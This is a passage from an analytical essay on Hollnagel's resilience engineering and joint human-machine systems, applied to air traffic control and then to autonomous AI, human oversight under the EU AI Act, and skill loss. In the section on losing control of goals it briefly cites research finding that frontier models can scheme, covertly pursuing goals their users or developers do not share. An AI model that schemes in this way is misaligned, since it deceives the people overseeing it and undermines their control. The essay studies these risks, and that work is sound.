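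Ashby's law does not show that the missing variety must come from people. It applies equally to human controllers and computers, and engineers can also reduce the number of disturbances. In *Reducing the gap between designers and users*, Laursen, Smoker and colleagues accept that people could leave real-time control if designers eliminated uncertainty and surprise, but they think this is unrealistic in aviation. IFATCA adds in its guidance that stricter procedures can reduce uncertainty but leave less flexibility on days of heavy weather. Hollnagel's argument therefore also depends on the claim that people cope better than machines with what designers failed to foresee.

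His radio figures show how much a busy system can depend on people adapting. The German controller made roughly 700 calls an hour. If each lasted 4.7 seconds, like the standard clearance, they would take up almost 55 minutes of the hour, not counting pilots' readbacks. At 3.0 seconds each, like the shortened clearance, they would take up 35 minutes. These totals are rough because calls vary in length, but work-as-imagined, with every call in full standard form, would barely fit into the hour.

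Hollnagel calls such adjustments approximate because people make them with limited time and information. He holds that they explain both why everyday work is safe and effective and why it sometimes goes wrong. To learn about them, a designer has to ask the people who do the work. Hollnagel and Dekker list questions from recent research projects, including "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do [to make this work]?"

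People's ability to adapt depends on how much control they have at the time. Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model distinguishes four modes of control. In strategic mode, a controller plans well ahead. In tactical mode, the controller follows known procedures and looks less far ahead. In opportunistic mode, the controller responds to whatever is most conspicuous, and in scrambled mode, the controller chooses actions almost at random. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton and colleagues put teams in charge of a simulated energy distribution system. They could reliably sort the teams' behaviour into the four modes, and the teams moved through the modes in order, as Hollnagel had predicted. If controllers do the same after a sudden failure puts them in scrambled mode, they will take time to recover, because they must pass through opportunistic mode before planning again.

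Staying in control also requires what resilience engineers call the four potentials: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. In the example of the crossing aircraft, the alert is part of monitoring and the instruction to climb is a response. Anticipation might mean realising an hour earlier that a storm will push traffic onto crossing routes, and learning might mean changing the routes after a near miss. Automating monitoring and response can weaken anticipation and learning if people no longer see the events they would have learned from.

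Managers and regulators need to learn too, but they receive feedback later. Hollnagel describes nested loops that run from the operator through local supervision and middle management to the regulator. Laws, policies and instructions pass down, while events, reports and trends pass up. Finding out whether a high-level recommendation worked can take months or years, and by then others will have filtered and interpreted the information several times. Organisations also tend to learn mainly what to avoid. A regulator may hear about the one shortened radio call that a pilot misunderstood, but never about the hundreds that kept traffic moving. These limits on feedback are a reason to let the people on duty redistribute functions, although a bad local habit may then go uncorrected for longer.

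### Adoption by air traffic controllers

IFATCA's 2024 guidance on new technology is based on the joint-system approach and draws heavily on Hollnagel and Woods. It recommends abandoning "levels of automation", the scales that rank systems from manual to fully automatic. IFATCA objects that the scale used by SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, treats eliminating the operator as the final goal. Without an operator, designers would have to predict every situation that could arise.

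The guidance sets out four steps for introducing a tool:

1. The project team documents why it wants the tool and whether it is solving the right problem.
2. It rates the tool's effect on ten controller competencies, such as situational awareness and teamwork. Each element of a competency gets a score from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive).
3. A human factors professional leads a study of how controllers actually work, including how they improvise and recover from errors.
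4. The team tests the tool on realistic traffic, gradually raising the load to the maximum.

IFATCA admits it is unclear who should do the rating. Controllers best understand the competencies and designers the technology, but controllers who dislike a tool may be biased against it.

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) describes how the federation has since used the guidance. Its representatives have drawn on the guidance in European research projects, and the guidance helped a European Commission expert group reach an acceptable definition of human-AI teaming. IFATCA wants AI tools designed and certified as parts of a joint system. It would accept extra workload from a new tool only if the tool tangibly improved safety and resilience. But IFATCA represents people whose jobs are at stake, and the report gives no results from a control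 room that has followed the guidance. A working paper published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, favours much more automation. It would automate conflict detection and resolution and turn controllers into "strategic airspace managers".

IFATCA's version is stricter than Hollnagel's. Its policy allows AI only as decision support and forbids it to replace the controller's decision, which permanently assigns one function to a person. Function congruence would let the machine make decisions while the controller is overloaded, provided the controller could take that function back.

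### The costs of overlap

Overlap requires people to stay competent at work that a machine usually does. IFATCA's policy review proposed training in automation failures and fallback procedures at least once a year, in addition to thorough training in any AI systems. The review says that air traffic management cannot meet rising traffic levels without new tools, but it also cites a policy that controllers should always be able to manage their area safely if those tools fail. Suppose a controller can handle 12 aircraft unaided and 18 with software. If the software fails with 18 in the sector, even yearly training is unlikely to enable the controller to manage them all safely. The unit must either keep traffic near 12, giving up much of the software's benefit, or have a way to reduce traffic quickly.

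Sharing a function can also leave people unsure who is performing it. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* identifies authority and responsibility as an unsolved problem for dynamic allocation. If the software tells one of the crossing aircraft to climb to 36,000 feet and the controller tells the other to do the same, they recreate the conflict 1,000 feet higher. Each may also leave the conflict for the other to resolve. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, require that people be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Meeting these two requirements would reduce the risk.

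These requirements do not establish who is in charge. In a conference talk reported by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (2025), Juan Alberto Besada Portas named clear roles among the conditions for controllers to accept automation. Overlap makes roles harder to define. IFATCA would distribute responsibility among designers, manufacturers, regulators, service providers and operators according to their actual control and knowledge. That may be a fair way to assign blame after an accident, but a controller cannot use it to decide whether to act in the next 30 seconds. An overlapping design still needs a rule for who is in charge of each function at any moment.

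Whether overlap works is also hard to measure. An operator's readiness for the unexpected is harder to quantify than delays or aircraft handled, and IFATCA's competency scores depend on opinion. Stanton's experiment suggests a more direct test, in which some teams would work with a fixed division of functions and others with an overlapping one. Researchers could then make the automation fail without warning and record how far each team's control deteriorates and how long the team takes to recover. Neither Hollnagel's slides nor IFATCA's guidance reports such a comparison.

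Finally, some processes are too fast for people and machines to share. Bainbridge had already concluded that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response. IFATCA also allows for automatic instructions in aviation, since its own policy is that controllers should not be liable if an automated system's resolution advisory (an instruction to avoid another aircraft) causes a loss of separation. A controller and a computer have time to check each other's solutions ten minutes before two aircraft meet, but in the last half-minute a contrary instruction from the controller could cause the collision that the computer's instruction was meant to prevent.

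## What Hollnagel's views imply for autonomous AI

### Hollnagel's own statements on AI

Hollnagel has written little about AI. His main statement is *The Many Meanings of AI*, a three-page opinion piece from the December 2021 issue of *HindSight*, a magazine on air traffic safety. In it, he recalls a 1980s joke among people who worked on expert systems, the first AI programs to sell on a large scale. They said "AI" meant "Anything Impossible" to hackers, "Anything Invincible" to the military and "Anything Interesting" to marketing departments. Hollnagel would like it to mean "Amplified Intelligence".

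A technology amplifies an ability when it extends what a person can do while the person keeps doing it, as a telescope extends sight. Hollnagel thinks amplification has worked well for physical abilities but less well for mental ones. He traces the difficulty to the mid-1940s, when engineers began to build partly self-controlling systems that were too fast and complicated for an unaided person. They often responded by substituting more technology for people in tasks that people could not do well enough.

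Hollnagel's argument against replacing people with technology assumes that people must stay in control at all times. Control depends on being aware of what one is doing and imagining what may come of it, and he writes that machines, unlike people, can do neither. People also understand the algorithms in digital systems poorly, and he considers AI "even worse in this respect". He concludes that people lose control "gradually and irretrievably" when technology that nobody fully understands replaces human functions.

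Hollnagel gives a plausible reason why the loss would be gradual. Each algorithm is a convenient solution to a well-defined problem, so people accept algorithms one at a time without seeing what they do in combination. When the combination causes trouble, people look for another technical fix. He blames the way people use the technology rather than the technology itself, which he calls "not even remotely intelligent".

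He gives no comparable reason why the loss should be irretrievable. The article describes nothing that would prevent an organisation from withdrawing a system and retraining its staff. People can also sometimes control what they do not fully understand. A hospital director cannot follow every decision a surgeon makes, but can compare results, set limits and suspend the surgeon. Hollnagel's argument therefore needs a further premise, that people cannot judge what the AI produces or cannot withdraw the AI when the results are bad.

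The article predates ChatGPT by almost a year, and his later work adds little on the subject. His 2023 slides and his 2024 paper with Dekker are about automation in general. His book *From Safety to Safely* (2026) has parts on the legacy of older safety thinking, complexity, accident investigation and the management of "systemic potentials", but AI does not appear in any of their titles. Most claims about what his ideas imply for autonomous AI are therefore other people's inferences.

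### Coordination among AI agents

The closest of these inferences comes from David Woods, with whom Hollnagel founded cognitive systems engineering. In his talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) asks how to design AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some authority of their own, to cooperate with people and each other when something disrupts the work. The conclusions are his own, but the talk applies the idea he shares with Hollnagel that the joint activity is the thing to design.

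Woods expects agents to misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and he expects more capable agents to do more damage. He borrows a 1950 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model of the world but cannot detect when the model has stopped matching the world. For example, a purchasing agent might keep ordering parts for a production line that closed yesterday.

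Connections between systems can spread the damage. Woods uses the failure of Amazon's cloud computing service on 20 October 2025 to illustrate how a breakdown in one layer of shared infrastructure can stop critical services for many seemingly unrelated organisations.

His main evidence is a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by tracing what the automation did in each. Automated systems sometimes overrode crews' attempts to fix a problem. One system could hide a fault in another, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Pilots could not always tell who or what had authority over a function, and the automation sometimes returned control to them late and abruptly. Yet the crews were central to resolving these problems, usually by reconfiguring the automation.

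These findings are consistent with Hollnagel's rejection of the substitution principle, since each added system changed the demands on the others. They also expose a weakness in function congruence. Rayo and colleagues found that hidden connections could make supposedly redundant equipment fail together, and the same could happen when two AI agents share a function. If each agent misses one fault in 100, both will miss about one in 10,000 when their misses are independent, but one in 100 when they miss the same faults, which is no better than using one agent.

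Eighteen cases drawn from incidents and accidents cannot show how often automation causes or prevents such trouble. Woods is also inferring from aircraft systems to AI agents. He proposes to test this inference directly by interrupting work in progress and measuring how well people and agents coordinate and then resume. He also wants displays that show what each agent will do next.

### From producing work to evaluating it

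Simkute and colleagues carry Bainbridge's argument over to office work in *Ironies of Generative AI*, a review of research on systems that produce text, code or images. They acknowledge that some studies found gains in productivity, but report that many others found people working ineffectively and losing productivity. They give four reasons:

- People move from producing work to evaluating it.
- The system restructures their workflow in unhelpful ways.
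- It interrupts them.
- It tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

A lawyer who used to draft contracts and now checks an AI's drafts has a job somewhat like that of Bainbridge's control-room operator. The lawyer must find errors in work that looks finished, with less of the practice that drafting provided. The comparison is imperfect because checking a contract is usually less urgent than controlling a chemical plant. Simkute and colleagues are also concerned with productivity, which differs from control because a slower worker may still be fully in control.

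One proposed remedy, "clear task allocation", seems to conflict with Hollnagel's deliberate overlap between human and machine functions. The two are compatible if, for example, a lawyer and an AI can both draft a clause but everyone knows which of them is currently drafting it.

Woods reports a study in which explanations from the AI, another obvious remedy, particularly for someone who shares Hollnagel's worry about comprehension, did not improve the joint performance of person and machine. The AI's assistance had both helpful and harmful effects as the difficulty of the problems varied. Woods gives no figures, so his account doesn't show how large the harm was.

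### Losing control of goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, developed an account that resembles Hollnagel's. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person or group in control must meet four conditions:

1. It can set goals and change them.
2. It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
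3. It has requisite variety.
4. The goals of its subsystems are sufficiently aligned with its own and with each other.

Their bibliography includes Ashby but neither Hollnagel nor Bainbridge, so the resemblance probably comes from a common source in cybernetics.

The first condition covers who chooses a process's intended course, as well as whether the process stays on it. Suppose a city lets an AI run its traffic lights to minimise the average journey time, and the AI copes with accidents and roadworks better than the city's engineers did. The traffic stays on its intended course, but if the council later wants to put pedestrians first and nobody can change the AI's objective, the council has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

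The fourth condition concerns the machine's aims, which Hollnagel largely takes for granted in his account of joint systems. Pilots may misunderstand an autopilot, and it may misinterpret their inputs, but it has no aims of its own to hide from them. Meinke and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, where scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer does not share. Sharing functions with a system that schemes could give it more opportunities to act on those goals. Hollnagel's advice to let work move freely between person and machine therefore needs a limit when people have reason to doubt the machine's aims.

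Chin and colleagues disagree with Hollnagel, at least implicitly, about comprehension and permanence. They think people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. They also regard partial losses of control as ordinary events, such as a person missing a train or a government losing an election. They care about whether people can recover, which depends on having other systems that can absorb the failure and let them rebuild.

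Skill is a good test of whether recovery is possible, because people who can no longer do a job cannot quickly take it back. Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors' detection rates after routine use of AI in a 2025 observational study at several centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. This design cannot by itself separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients. Liu and colleagues state a similar conclusion in the title of a 2026 paper, *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance*.

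Neither title implies that the damage is permanent. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose "proximal state nudging", a way of designing AI assistance to reduce the loss of skill. This research supports Hollnagel's claim that the loss happens "gradually" more than his claim that it happens "irretrievably".

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

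A company could comply with the Act by fully automating a decision and appointing someone to approve the results, which would be the kind of left-over job Bainbridge described. Because the Act's duty applies to design, a provider could instead involve the person while the decision is still open. The Act calls for overseers to have competence, training and authority, but it does not require them to keep making such decisions themselves, so their skill may still decay.

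Simple arithmetic shows how hard the approver's job can be. Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly overturns. Oversight reduces the number of mistakes only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 10 wrong. The overseer corrects five of these but also overturns 2% of the 990 correct decisions, or about 20. The number of mistakes rises from 10 to about 25. The overseer would reduce mistakes only by overturning fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. If the AI got only one application in 1,000 wrong, and the overseer still corrected half of its mistakes, the limit would be about one in 2,000.

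The overseer's task thus becomes harder as the AI improves, even if the overseer stays equally alert. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that people monitoring AI also find it hard to concentrate, especially when it works well. She adds that faults in more advanced systems are harder to recognise.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and each decision as separate. An overseer who prevents one disaster may be worth having despite many needless corrections. A person who reviews a month of decisions might also notice that the AI refuses almost everyone from one district, a pattern no one could see in a single application. This slower oversight avoids much of Bainbridge's difficulty, though it comes too late for the people already refused.

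A computer can check some kinds of work. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so nobody has to understand how the author found the proof. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its AI model Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Engineers had earlier needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. The checker can be far simpler than the AI, which weakens Hollnagel's assumption that people lose control of whatever they do not fully understand.

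Somebody must still judge whether the AI proved the right property. A program proven never to crash with a memory error could still give wrong answers. In Hollnagel's terms, the proof shows that the software conforms to work-as-imagined, and a person must check whether that matches the work people actually do with it. Many other tasks, such as deciding which patient a doctor should see first, have no agreed property to prove.

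### Hollnagel's own fixed list

Hollnagel arguably replaced the Fitts list with a shorter one. He rejects the list on the grounds that nobody can describe the capabilities of people and machines apart from their context. Yet he assigns anticipatory control to people and compensatory control to machines, which is also a general claim about what each does better. His 2023 slides state it as "Machines are reactive, but humans are proactive."

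The 2021 article has a similar tension. Hollnagel criticises a 2019 strategy from FABEC, a European air traffic partnership, for repeating Fitts's approach by giving controllers the challenging work they do best and machines the routine work. But he also recommends using digital technology to support what people do well. He doesn't want to hand the rest to machines, but a designer following this advice would still need to know what people do well.

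Hollnagel's description of machines was already too broad for the conflict-detection software that air traffic controllers use, and it is even harder to defend for AI. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) notes that deep learning systems, which learn statistical patterns from data, can outperform people at some games. A program that plays chess or Go well has to look ahead, because the value of a move depends on the replies it allows.

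The same paper reports that language models have performed remarkably well on tasks nobody explicitly trained them to do. This ability may help them in the unforeseen situations that Hollnagel expects people to handle.

Games and language tasks differ greatly from running a hazardous process in real time, and success at them does not show that a machine is aware of anything. But a controller needs accurate predictions early enough to act on them, and Hollnagel does not explain what awareness would add to those predictions. The same objection applies to Endsley's statement that AI merely recognises statistical patterns and has no common sense. Her warnings about monitoring do not depend on that statement, because people can struggle to supervise a machine whether or not it anticipates events.

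Hollnagel can answer that changing capabilities are a reason to avoid fixed allocation. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* provides much of this reply by distinguishing an actor's intrinsic capabilities from its functional ones, which depend on the circumstances. An AI that usually reads X-rays better than a radiologist may do worse on images from a new scanner, because they differ statistically from the images it learned from. The paper recommends that people and machines share tasks or pass them back and forth according to who has the advantage at the time. It cites field studies of hospital, emergency and military teams whose members take over each other's roles in this way.

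On this view, progress in AI refutes Hollnagel's list of human and machine abilities, which supports his objection to relying on such lists. A designer who reserves all forecasting for people, believing that machines cannot imagine outcomes, has to start again once machines forecast well, whereas a design that lets tasks shift between people and machines can adapt.

The reply creates a problem for Hollnagel, however, because giving each task to whoever has the advantage at the time is the compensatory principle applied minute by minute. If AI has the advantage in almost every situation, it will receive almost all the work, and people will lose their skills just as they would under the left-over principle. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* avoids this outcome by assuming that people will always know or notice things that machines cannot, a prediction about AI that may turn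 out to be wrong.

Hollnagel's complementarity principle gives a different reason to keep people involved, which is to preserve skill and control even when a machine would do the work better. That can mean accepting worse results. Suppose an AI misses 20 tumours in every 1,000 and a radiologist misses 50. If the radiologist reads one scan in ten alone to stay in practice, the expected number of missed tumours rises from 20 to 23. The hospital could avoid most of those extra misses by having the radiologist record a judgment first and the AI check the scan afterwards.
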